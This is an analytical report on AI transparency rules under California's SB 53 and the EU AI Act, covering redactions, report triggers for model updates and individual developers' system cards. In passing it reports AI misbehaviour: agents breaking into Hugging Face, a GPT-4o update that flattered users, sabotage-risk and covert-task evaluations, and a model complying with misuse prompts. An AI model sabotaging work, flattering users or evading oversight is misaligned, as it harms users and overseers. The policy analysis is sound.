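A company that has to write a detailed Model Report could decide that the regulator is the right audience for its test results, and cut its system card to the high-level summary that Measure 10.2 describes. The public would no longer see the virology score, though the company could truthfully say that it had reported more to the authorities than ever before. Lawyers might welcome a shorter card because it contains fewer statements that someone could compare with the confidential file.

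The new duty could also encourage public reporting. Once staff have written up a test for the AI Office, publishing an edited version takes little extra work. Business customers still want to read about risks before they buy, and a company that claims to be careful needs something to show them. California's law also requires large developers to publish something about risks, though its minimum is low.

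So far, the leading cards do not fit the pessimistic prediction. Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed the Code, but they still published detailed cards after the EU's duties began to apply, Anthropic for Opus 4.5 and OpenAI for Astra. The Astra card came out a month after enforcement started. Google, which also signed, was adding information to its cards in the same period.

These cases are weak evidence about the long run. The companies had formed their publishing habits before they had to write Model Reports, and OpenAI had a special reason to be open after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A card can also get longer overall but contain less about biology. The low scores in the 2025 Transparency Index can't settle the question either, because the index assessed models from before the EU's duties applied.

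Researchers could run a better test by applying the STREAM criteria, which Reed and colleagues used, to the biology sections of successive cards from the same company. This would show whether the cards explain more or less about each evaluation than they did in spring 2025. Meta would be a useful comparison, since it has to keep technical documentation but has not promised to write Model Reports. If signatories' cards met fewer of the criteria each year while Meta's did not, the confidential reports would be a likely cause.

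## Redaction of trade secrets and security-sensitive content

SB 53 lets developers remove sensitive passages from the documents they must publish, but requires them to say what kind of material they removed and why. Companies have no such duty when they publish a voluntary system card. OpenAI explained why it withheld GPT-4's size and training method, but a company could also leave out a subject without saying so.

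### What a developer may remove

The rule is in subdivision (f) of section 22757.12, which Public.Law reproduces. It applies to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the section, chiefly release reports and frameworks. A developer may make redactions that are necessary for one of five purposes:

- **To protect its trade secrets,** such as an unusual method of filtering training data.
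- **To protect its cybersecurity,** for example by hiding how it stores unreleased models.
- **To protect public safety,** for example by hiding a way around a model's refusals on weapons.
- **To protect US national security,** which could cover a test based on classified work.
- **To comply with another federal or state law,** such as a privacy law.

The first two purposes cover only the developer's own secrets and systems. If an outside evaluator wants its test questions kept secret, the developer needs another ground for redacting them, such as public safety. The list does not include embarrassment, fear of lawsuits, or commercial harm that falls short of losing a trade secret.

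The statute does not define "necessary", and nobody has to approve a redaction in advance, so the developer initially decides what to redact. The ordinary meaning of the word suggests that the developer should remove no more than it has to. For example, if blacking out the name of a chemical makes a paragraph safe to publish, removing the whole paragraph is not necessary.

### The explanation and the five-year record

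A developer that publishes a redacted document must include a description of the "character and justification" of what it removed. This presumably means saying what kind of information it withheld and why. For example, it might write that it had removed two sentences about a weakness in its biology filter because attackers could exploit the weakness. The developer needs to explain the redaction only as far as the concern behind it permits. If even mentioning the filter would help attackers, the developer could say only that it had removed something for public safety.

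The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years. The statute does not specify when that period starts or require the developer to show the information to anyone. The Attorney General would presumably have to demand it in an investigation or a lawsuit, whereas the EU's AI Office should already have most of what a company cuts from a public summary. New York's legislature first passed a stricter rule. In the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which lawmakers have since rewritten, developers had to give state officials the unredacted safety protocol on request, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025).

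The retained text could matter most after an accident. If a model contributed to a disaster three years after its release, investigators could compare what the company knew with what it published.

### Details that never reach the summary

Large developers only have to publish "summaries" of their risk assessments. Suppose one page of a company's 80-page internal assessment describes a safeguard that failed. If the company publishes the assessment with that page blacked out, it must explain the redaction. It could instead publish a three-page summary that never mentions the failure, and the statute does not make clear whether subdivision (f) applies to that omission.

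On a narrow reading, details left out of the summary are not redactions. To redact means to remove something from a document, and the duty to keep the "unredacted information" implies that a fuller version exists. The company wrote its summary from scratch and removed nothing from it. Treating every missing detail as a redaction would also be unworkable, because the company would have to account for everything in the other 77 pages.

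The broad reading starts from subdivision (c), which requires the release report to summarize the assessments and their results. If the failed safeguard was an important result, a summary without it is incomplete, and only subdivision (f) allows a developer to withhold required information. Otherwise, a company could avoid explaining an omission by deleting the sentence from a draft instead of blacking it out.

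The narrow reading fits the statute's wording better for ordinary details, such as the exact prompts used in a test. The broad reading is more convincing when a company leaves out an entire assessment or a result that would change a reader's view of the risk. In the many cases that fall in between, a developer can omit information with little legal danger because the statute sets no minimum level of detail. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk helps only partly. It would cover a company that falsely claimed all its safeguards had worked, but the company could avoid this problem by not discussing how well they worked.

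The rule therefore gives developers a reason to omit information instead of marking a redaction. A developer that marks a redaction must explain it and keep a record for five years, and may face questions from journalists. On the narrow reading, a developer can avoid these burdens by leaving the detail out of the summary.

### Marked redactions in Anthropic's risk reports

Since January 2026, the most closely examined redactions have been in Anthropic's risk reports, which are separate from its system cards. Anthropic uses the risk reports to argue at length that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. It is not clear that SB 53's redaction rule applies to these reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, states that it may serve some regulatory requirements but that the company addresses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in "separate compliance frameworks".

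The practice began before the law took effect. Anthropic (2025) redacted text in a pilot report in October 2025, and METR (2025), which saw the full version, found the redactions justified on balance. METR had also redacted its own evaluation of GPT-5. Its staff member Lucas Sato listed what it had removed, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning.

Developers have less need to redact release reports. The seven basic facts in them contain no secrets, and a company writes its summaries for the public, so it can leave out sensitive points while drafting. Anthropic, by contrast, lets employees and some outside reviewers read a fuller version of its risk reports, and removes passages from that version before publishing it.

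In the February report, Anthropic redacted an entire appendix, including its title, and explained this only in a footnote citing "public safety considerations". In another footnote, it gave the same reason for removing something from a passage on model security, which says that a second employee must approve requests for access to model weights. There, readers can at least tell what the missing text was about. If SB 53 did apply, Anthropic would have to describe the kind of information in the missing appendix, unless the description itself would endanger the public.

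Anthropic explained its approach to redaction more fully in the related *Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of Anthropic or other organisations. The report gives two reasons for redacting text: publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would expose confidential business information without enough public benefit to justify it.

Under the second reason, Anthropic weighs its own loss against the public's gain. Under California's SB 53, the only question is whether a redaction is necessary to protect something on the statute's list. Anthropic's test could therefore allow it to withhold business information that is not a trade secret. But it could also require the company to publish a trade secret that the public badly needed to know, which SB 53 would let it redact.

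### What an outside reviewer could confirm

METR received Anthropic's unredacted sabotage risk report and checked all five redactions. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) considers what Anthropic removed, whether the company's stated reasons were sound, whether it weighed the public interest fairly, and whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements with the company.

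Anthropic labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR broadly accepted the labels, but found that one of the four intellectual property passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Under SB 53, Anthropic could redact that passage only if it qualified as a trade secret or met another ground for redaction. METR would also have added "operational security" to the public safety label.

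METR concluded that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though it thought part of one passage could have been published with little downside. The redacted text had no large influence on METR's conclusions, which makes it less likely that the text contains a reason to reject the report.

Some information that Anthropic left out without marking the omission had more effect on METR's assessment. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might encourage a model to seek power. The public report mentions that the scan failed on a "small minority" of tasks. METR learned privately that this meant 4% and that people had done a basic check of those tasks. After receiving this and other details, METR downgraded an objection from "significant" to "minor".

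METR also learned of flaws in a test of whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out a suspicious task during ordinary work. The flaws meant that Anthropic had probably overstated the model's ability to do this. METR became slightly less worried about the model's performance on that test, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments. It did not assess whether Anthropic should have included such facts in the public report.

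A later METR review found a more serious problem in text that had no marked redaction. In its February risk report, Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate research and development. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, and wrote that none believed it met the threshold. Five had initially given a different answer, as Anthropic had disclosed in the system card. But according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never directly answered the question, even after Anthropic followed up. METR called the report's statement about the survey inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

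METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that view on other evidence, including its own tests. A reader looking only for redactions would have found nothing wrong with the survey result.

An outside review also depends on the company's cooperation. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five employees. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything, but METR wants future agreements to limit the company's control to redactions.

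Anthropic withheld a whole incident from its next risk report, published in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company had its own model Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. Mythos 5 rated the incident among the most informative about model alignment and wrote that Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic published this criticism, which alerted readers to the importance of the missing incident, although a company's own model is not an independent reviewer.

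Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report appeared. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) praised the company's candour, but only on the assumption that it had not silently left out the worst.

### One weapons test reported in four ways

Suppose a developer tests whether a model can correct mistakes in a laboratory procedure relevant to biological weapons. The developer decides beforehand that a score of 60% would require stronger safeguards. The new model scores 57%, up from 35% for its predecessor.

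| What the developer publishes | What a reader learns | What a reader cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores and the threshold | The model is just below the threshold and has improved greatly | Which steps it helped with |
| A decision that the model is below the threshold | The developer ran a test and considered the result acceptable | How close the model came, or how much it had improved |
| A marked redaction in place of the result, citing public safety | The developer has a result that it considers too sensitive to publish | Whether the result is reassuring |
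| Nothing about the test | Nothing | Whether the developer ran the test at all |

The scores are the most useful to a reader and would not help anyone make a weapon, so a developer would struggle to show that withholding them was necessary for public safety. It would have a much better case for redacting the steps where the model gave the most help.

A threshold decision is harder to interpret because the developer can change the threshold. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. By August 2026, it covered only AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. If it had published only that the models did not meet the threshold, readers would not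 have known how much help they might give.

The marked redaction reveals less about the model than the threshold decision does, but it lets outsiders see that a result exists and ask about it specifically. A developer could also publish the scores and the decision and redact only the dangerous steps. SB 53 allows that, but it probably also allows the developer to publish the decision alone, without noting that it left out the scores.

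## Which model updates require a new report

After releasing a model, developers keep closing loopholes, training it further and connecting it to new tools, often under the same name. California requires a new release report only for substantial changes, and large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide which changes qualify. EU law requires providers to keep a model's documentation current throughout its life. Signatories of the Code of Practice must also revise the Model Report when their reasons for accepting a model's risks no longer hold.

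### California's "substantially modified version"

SB 53, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Because smaller modifications need no report, a developer can avoid some reports by treating a release as a version of an older model. The statute does not define the difference between a new model and a modified one. Product names are not a reliable guide, because a company may give a lightly changed model a new number or heavily retrain one under the old name.

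Large developers must describe in their frameworks "how the large frontier developer determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough" to need a report. On one reading, the company's own test determines whether a release needs a report. If that test counts only releases that reach a new danger threshold, a release that doesn't reach one needs no report, however much the model has improved. On another reading, the framework only explains how the company decides, and a court could still find that the decision was wrong.

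The second reading is more convincing. The duty to report also binds smaller frontier developers, who do not have to write a framework, so "substantially modified" must have a meaning that does not depend on any company's definition. But the phrase's ordinary meaning is little help in close cases, and the law has no procedure for clarifying it. According to the full text at AGORA, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this review does not cover "substantially modified".

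An update can also bring a model under the law for the first time. Operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification all count toward the threshold of 10^26. For example, if a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. Because no earlier version was a frontier model, the updated model is a new frontier model and needs a report, whether or not the developer considers the change substantial.

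### The tests in developers' frameworks

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version of 17 April), Google assesses how close a new frontier model comes to the framework's danger thresholds before first releasing the model externally. A later version of the model counts as a substantial modification, and needs another full assessment, if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes that the increase "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks.

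After a round of additional training, Google checks the first condition by comparing the new version with the last fully assessed version on origin, size, modality and general test scores. For the second, it may run a short form of its danger tests to confirm that the model is still below the thresholds.

Comparing each update with the last version that the developer fully assessed is sensible because small gains can add up. If a developer releases five updates and each raises the model's score on a weapons test by four points, none looks like a big change from its immediate predecessor, but the fifth scores 20 points higher than the last fully assessed version.

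The second condition makes the test much narrower. Google's example is a version that reaches a critical capability level its predecessor had not. A model that improved from 35% to 57% on a weapons test with a threshold of 60% might not count as substantially modified, because it would still be below the threshold, which was Google's reason for accepting the risk. Google also sets alert thresholds somewhat below the critical ones, which could catch this model. If they didn't, the public might get no report on a large and worrying improvement.

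Both conditions also depend on an increase in what the model can do. If a company relaxes a filter so that chemists get fewer refusals, the model gains no new capability, so the change falls outside the test even if the filter was the main reason for accepting the risk. Google evaluates its safeguards in a separate part of the framework.

Google wrote this test to decide when to repeat an assessment, and the passage does not mention public reports. Google presumably uses the test for SB 53 too, since the law's wording is almost the same. But Google may skip the full assessment for a small private release to trusted testers if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, while SB 53 counts such a release as a deployment unless its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could then have to publish a report with little assessment to summarize.

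OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), names California's law among those it covers. The framework has no express test for when a model has been substantially modified, but it does say when OpenAI will revise its EU Model Report. OpenAI will do so if it has good reason to think that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the model's risks. Examples include further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident.

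OpenAI limits its test for when a model needs a new report to models subject to the EU AI Act, even though it treats the Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document. This limit may make little practical difference, because OpenAI also offers its leading models in Europe. Still, the framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing a new report in California when a model meets the test. It is doubtful that this satisfies SB 53, which requires the framework to describe how the company decides when a new report is needed.

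Two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) issued a framework that it said complied with the law, but it included no test for modified models. The version that xAI (2026) adopted on 30 June has none either. xAI promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year and says it "may" run smaller evaluations at certain points, such as the release of an updated model or a serious incident. The wording is close to OpenAI's, probably because both companies drew on the EU Code. xAI also requires risk evaluations before public release but doesn't explain how much of that work it repeats for an update.

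Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) identifies the Frontier Compliance Framework as the company's policy under SB 53, while the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. In the same announcement, Anthropic proposes a federal law requiring developers to update their system cards "if models are substantially modified". It takes the phrase from California's law but does not suggest a definition.

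Meta published a new report when it improved its model Muse Spark. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the original safety report on 8 April, together with the company's current framework. The new report, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, includes tests in all three risk areas of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. A company that publishes such a report for every point release has little need for a definition of "substantially modified", but nothing in these reports obliges Meta to continue.

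Because large developers must follow their frameworks, they have a reason to keep these tests vague. A promise to consider running an evaluation is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to publish a new report after any ten-point gain on a weapons test. *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California must make when implementing the law. For updates, a developer could reasonably state which earlier version it uses as a baseline, which tests it compares and how large a change requires a new report.

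### When EU documents need an update

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers to keep the technical file up to date, and it does not limit this duty to substantial changes. If a provider trains a model further, it must revise the file's entry for training compute.

The Commission's guidelines treat anything a provider does to a model after its large initial training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. For a point release, the provider therefore normally revises the existing file instead of creating a new one. Google's framework similarly treats versions as the same model if "their base capabilities stem primarily from the same foundational training run".

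Under this rule, several products with different names can count as one model. xAI lists about September 2024 as the start of training for Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast in its training-data disclosure. The shared date is consistent with a shared initial training run but does not prove there was one.

The Model Report has its own test, which OpenAI copied into its framework. It depends on whether the company's reasons for accepting the risk still hold, so it can require an update even when the model has not changed. For example, if another company released a tool that made up for the model's failures at weapons work, the developer would have to reconsider its report. The relaxed chemistry filter, which falls outside Google's test, could also require an update under this test.

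Signatories must also consider every six months whether the reports on their most capable models need an update. As OpenAI describes the rule, no update is necessary in any of three cases:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer than one that has already gone through the full process.

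The second exception means a company does not have to rewrite a report that will soon matter less. But if the new model's launch is delayed by several months, people keep using the older model while officials have an outdated report on it.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. The modified model's total would then exceed 4 × 10^25, so the company would also take on the duties for systemic risk.

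Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than this. A bank that adapted the same model to its own documents with 10^21 operations would use one thirty-thousandth of the original compute. The rule sensibly exempts the bank from documenting a model whose training it knows little about. But even brief training can greatly affect safety. For example, someone could train an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests while staying far below the one-third threshold.

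California has no equivalent rule. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second company adds 4 × 10^25. In the EU, the second company becomes the provider of the modified model because it used more than a third of the original compute. In California, the modified model's total of 1.3 × 10^26 is above the threshold, but apparently neither company has to report on it, because neither used 10^26 operations itself. A court could require a report only by counting the first company's training as the second company's own.

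### Addenda and unannounced changes

Before the laws applied, companies usually published a full system card for a major release and an addendum for a smaller one. Anthropic published an addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and OpenAI published one the following month for GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming. Addenda save work for writers and readers, since most of the original card still applies.

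A very short addendum is risky under SB 53 because a substantially modified version needs a report "containing all of the following", which means the full list of facts and, for a large developer, the four summaries. An addendum with only new test results would leave out the supported languages and intended uses. The developer could argue that the addendum and the original card form one larger document, which the law allows. Google DeepMind links its cards this way, with the Gemini 3.1 Pro card referring readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the rules on use. That is probably enough as long as the older card stays online and its statements are also true of the new model.

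Developers sometimes update a model without publishing a new system card. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. xAI cites OpenAI's account of the episode to explain why it tests its own models for sycophancy. Even if SB 53 had covered GPT-4o at the time, OpenAI could have argued that the update needed no report because it changed the model's behavior without making the model more capable of causing a catastrophe.

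Outsiders have trouble detecting small changes to a model. When Google DeepMind changed a single sentence in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card on 7 August 2026, a website that tracks companies' terms noticed by comparing the two texts. But someone who suspects that a model has changed can only ask it the same questions again, and the answers vary even when the model stays the same. Neither law requires developers to publish a log of small changes.

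### Three updates compared

Suppose a large developer offers a frontier model in California and the EU and has signed the Code of Practice. The table shows what three updates would probably require.

| Update | California | EU | Voluntary practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small safety fix that closes a way around the model's refusals on nerve agents | No new report | Revise the technical file if an entry changes; normally leave the Model Report as it is | Usually no new card |
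| A point release with much more reinforcement learning | A full report by launch if the change is substantial | Revise the file; update the Model Report if the new abilities undermine the reasons for accepting the risk | An addendum, as for Claude Opus 4.1, or a separate report, as for Muse Spark 1.1 |
| A new agent product on unchanged weights | Probably no new report | Update the Model Report if the product materially increases risk | Varies; OpenAI added an appendix on one product to the GPT-6 Astra card |

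Point releases are the updates most likely to cause disputes in California. Two companies could make the same improvement to similar models and only one might publish a report, because their frameworks differ. In the EU, both would at least have to record the additional training in their files.

For the agent product, the two laws differ in what they regulate. SB 53 applies to a version of a model and treats "combination with other software" as something people do with a model. A developer that gives its chatbot control of the user's computer can therefore say that the model is the same as before, even though the product can now carry out a cyberattack that the chatbot could only have described. Google's test would not normally help, because Google applies it after additional training, and this change involves none. Google does try to anticipate the problem in its original assessment by testing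 a model with the kinds of tools that people will probably build around it.

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a similar case. Muse Spark Contemplating is a mode in which several agents based on Muse Spark work together on difficult problems. Meta tested it in all three risk areas and concluded that it stayed within the same risk thresholds as Muse Spark. That result was not guaranteed, because coordinated agents can sometimes solve problems that a single agent cannot. SB 53 probably would not have required a developer in Meta's position to publish the tests or the result unless it had also trained the model substantially further.

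### The dispute over Gemini 3.5

Google reportedly released Gemini 3.5 in 2026 without a card comparable to those of its rivals. This claim is hard to assess because "Gemini 3.5" could refer to more than one model. By 7 August, Google DeepMind's list of its latest model cards included Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so at least one Gemini 3.5 model had a card. The list also included Gemini 3.6 Flash. A card for a 3.5 Flash model could have dropped off the list when its successor appeared, so its absence would be weak evidence that Google never published one.

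The list had no card for a Gemini 3.5 Pro, but that would violate SB 53 only if Google had deployed such a model, not just announced it.

The earlier complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose card appeared about three weeks late, was much clearer. According to Fortune (2025), critics said the missing card broke promises that Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google explained that the release was experimental. If SB 53 had applied, that explanation would have helped only if the release was mainly a test, which is hard to argue for a model that Google promoted as its most capable.

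If "comparable" means as long or detailed as Anthropic's cards, the complaint about Gemini 3.5 may be fair, but SB 53 does not require that much detail. If it means that a card was missing, whether that broke the law depends partly on facts Google has not made public. One is whether the model's training used more than 10^26 operations, which is less likely for a small model such as Flash-Lite. Another is whether the model came from a new initial training run. If it did not, Google could treat it as a version of an earlier Gemini model and apply its own two-part test to decide whether the change was substantial. Google does not have to publish the result if it decides the change was not substantial.

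## Developers that had no regular practice of publishing system cards

Release-report laws can add the most where a developer's own documentation was missing, late or thin. In the 2025 Transparency Index, Amazon scored 39 out of 100, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18 and xAI 14. But whether California's law applies depends on how much compute a developer used, so some of the companies that publish least may have no obligations under it.

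### Which duties apply to which company

xAI is the clearest case. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times California's threshold. Stanford Law School wrote that no existing model met the threshold and left xAI off its list of companies the law would cover, but xAI itself issued a framework to comply with the law. Its later hardware also makes coverage likely. Quartz (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 was trained on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips. If each chip performed 9 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 20,000 of them would reach 10^26 in about nine weeks.

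The totals for Chinese models are much lower where the developers have published enough to calculate them. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, from December 2024, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The same formula gives about 3.0 × 10^24 operations for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 4.8 × 10^24 for the largest open model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series, both from 2025. None of the three models reached even the EU's threshold of 10^25. All three companies have since released stronger models, which may have used far more training compute.

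Microsoft said in 2025 that it had trained its MAI-1-preview model on about 15,000 H100 chips. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama, these chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in 19 days and California's threshold of 10^26 in a little over six months, so the model probably crossed the EU's threshold but not California's.

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue above $500 million | California release report | EU duties | Certainty |
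|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | About 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 (estimate) | Yes, with affiliates | Seven facts and four summaries | All, including systemic risk | High |
| Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B; Muse Spark unclear | Yes | Both parts, if Muse Spark exceeded 10^26 | Systemic risk for the largest Llama; probably for Muse Spark | High for Llama, low for Muse Spark |
| Microsoft | Probably 10^25 to 10^26 for MAI-1-preview | Yes | Both parts for any model of its own above 10^26 | Probably systemic risk | Medium |
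| Amazon | Unclear for its Nova models | Yes | Both parts for any model above 10^26 | Basic duties; systemic risk above 10^25 | Low |
| Nvidia | About 1.8 × 10^25 for Nemotron-4 340B | Yes | None for that model | Systemic risk for that model | High for that model, low for newer ones |
| Mistral | About 2 × 10^25 for Large 2 (estimate) | Probably not in 2025 | None for Large 2 | Probably systemic risk for Large 2 | Medium |
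| DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10^24 for V3 | Unclear | None for V3 | Basic duties, reduced if the licence is open | High for V3, low for newer models |
| Alibaba | 4.8 × 10^24 for the largest open Qwen3 | Yes | None for that model | Same as DeepSeek | High for that model, low for newer ones |
| Moonshot | 3.0 × 10^24 for Kimi K2 | Unclear | None for Kimi K2 | Same as DeepSeek | High for Kimi K2, low for Kimi K3 |

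The EU column shows what each model's size implies. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### xAI, from no card to a card on release day

In May 2025, xAI missed its own deadline for publishing a final safety framework. Çelebi (2025) reports that the company's earlier draft covered only unspecified future models "not currently in development". In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Fortune (2025) reports that the company claimed it had tested the model internally but gave no details.

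xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, about six weeks after the launch. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) followed in September and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November. So the company had started to publish cards regularly before SB 53 took effect, and it published the first of these before the governor signed the law.

Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reports that xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and soon violated it by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. In 2025, California could not fine a company for breaking its own safety policy, but it now can under SB 53.

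SB 53's influence is easiest to see in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (7 April 2026). xAI lists supported languages and output modalities, and intended uses and restrictions, under headings close to the statute's wording. It also gives an email address for inquiries, which appears to belong to the press office. The opening of the Grok 4.1 card has no such headings. The law is the most likely reason for the additions, since little else would prompt a company to list languages.

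The EU's Code of Practice probably shaped the card too. Besides weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the card covers "harmful manipulation", which is on the Code's list of risks but not California's.

The Grok 4.20 card has no release date, and in it xAI describes the model as already public. Unless xAI had posted an earlier version of the card or put the required information on another page, this report was late. xAI also says that outsiders tested an early version of the model for refusals and deception, but doesn't name them or report what they found. Some of the company's own results are unfavorable. When a system prompt encouraged misuse, the model complied in 32% of cases, up from 20% for Grok 4.1. The card also contradicts itself about a set of gene-cloning problems. The text says Grok 4.20 did worse than humans, but the table gives the model 67% and humans 60%.

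SpaceXAI, as the company was by then called, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Forkast wrote that there was no model card. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days later. SB 53 allows this delay only if SpaceXAI had already published the required information elsewhere. The company had told EU users to expect access in mid-July, so the card may have been timed for the EU launch.

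The new card was longer, at 22 pages instead of eight, but it no longer had the list of supported languages, the contact address for inquiries or the section on loss of control that were added in April. SpaceXAI calls its virology and chemistry results "sub-threshold" without giving the thresholds. The company says the card's primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities and so show where it is most useful.

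That purpose makes the comparisons with rivals important, and one of them was misleading. On CyberGym, a hacking test, the original card gave Grok 4.5 80.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 0.0%, with a footnote saying that Opus had refused every task. The version of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) dated 20 July gives Opus 78.1%, a result Anthropic had measured without safeguards. The revision also seems to have introduced a mistake. In the original card, Grok and Opus each scored about 85% on a search test, but the revised card gives them 38.4% and 40.7%, exactly their scores on a database test one page earlier.

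SpaceXAI's reporting improved with Grok 4.6. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) gives the release date as 12 August, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has the same date. Five days later, the company corrected the card's results for hacking, self-harm and honesty, and this time it listed the changes at the front. The card also ties its biology tests to the company's framework, as summaries required by California law should.

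In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI doesn't explain why it places the model's score of 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test below its safety thresholds, or make clear what score would have exceeded them. OpenAI's threshold for what appears to be the same test was 31%, though the two companies may have used different versions or scoring methods.

SpaceXAI thanks 14 outside partners by name, mostly for testing the model on useful work such as coding and design. It does not name the evaluators who checked the model's hacking abilities without safeguards, and reports only that they "corroborated" its results. SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) publicized a favorable biosecurity analysis by LatchBio, but that appeared on 1 September, almost three weeks after the release.

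Grok 4.7 has an official card covering capabilities and safeguards, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*. Cursor, a coding company, trained the model jointly with SpaceXAI on a larger base model than Grok 4.6's. The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* reports that Elon Musk put it at 2.1 trillion parameters, whereas the Grok 4.6 card describes a family of about 1.5 trillion. SpaceXAI would have difficulty arguing that Grok 4.7 was too small a change to need a report, because its base model is new.

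EU law made a visible difference to the disclosure of training data. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of the 2025 Index, gave the company zero on disclosure of how it acquired data. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated for Grok 4.6 on that model's release day, follows the EU template. SpaceXAI published it while still fighting California's training-data law in court. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) examines that case.

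### Meta's move from model details to risk reports

Meta had published model cards for years. Its Llama cards detailed how it built the models, including chip-hours and emissions, but covered severe risks such as weapons only briefly.

Meta's reporting changed with the release of Muse Spark in April 2026. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers the three risk areas in Meta's framework and presents the evidence behind the decision to launch. Meta promises to explain in such reports why it released a model, which SB 53 does not require, and to acknowledge where its tests fell short.

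Meta disclosed in its July report on Muse Spark 1.1 that, before safeguards, the model reached the "high risk" threshold in the company's framework, though not for loss of control. Meta released the model after concluding that safeguards had reduced the risk in every area to "moderate or lower".

It is uncertain whether SB 53 required any of this. Fortune (2026) reports Meta's claim that its new methods can produce a model as capable as Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta's card for Maverick implies that training it took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, so by that claim an equally capable model would now need only about 2 × 10^23. Meta presumably used much more for Muse Spark, a stronger model, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

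### Mistral's thinner public record

Mistral's score on the Transparency Index fell from 55 in 2024 to 18 in 2025, partly because the Index became stricter. The company's environmental study of its Large 2 model was unusually thorough, but it did not address whether the model could help with a cyberattack.

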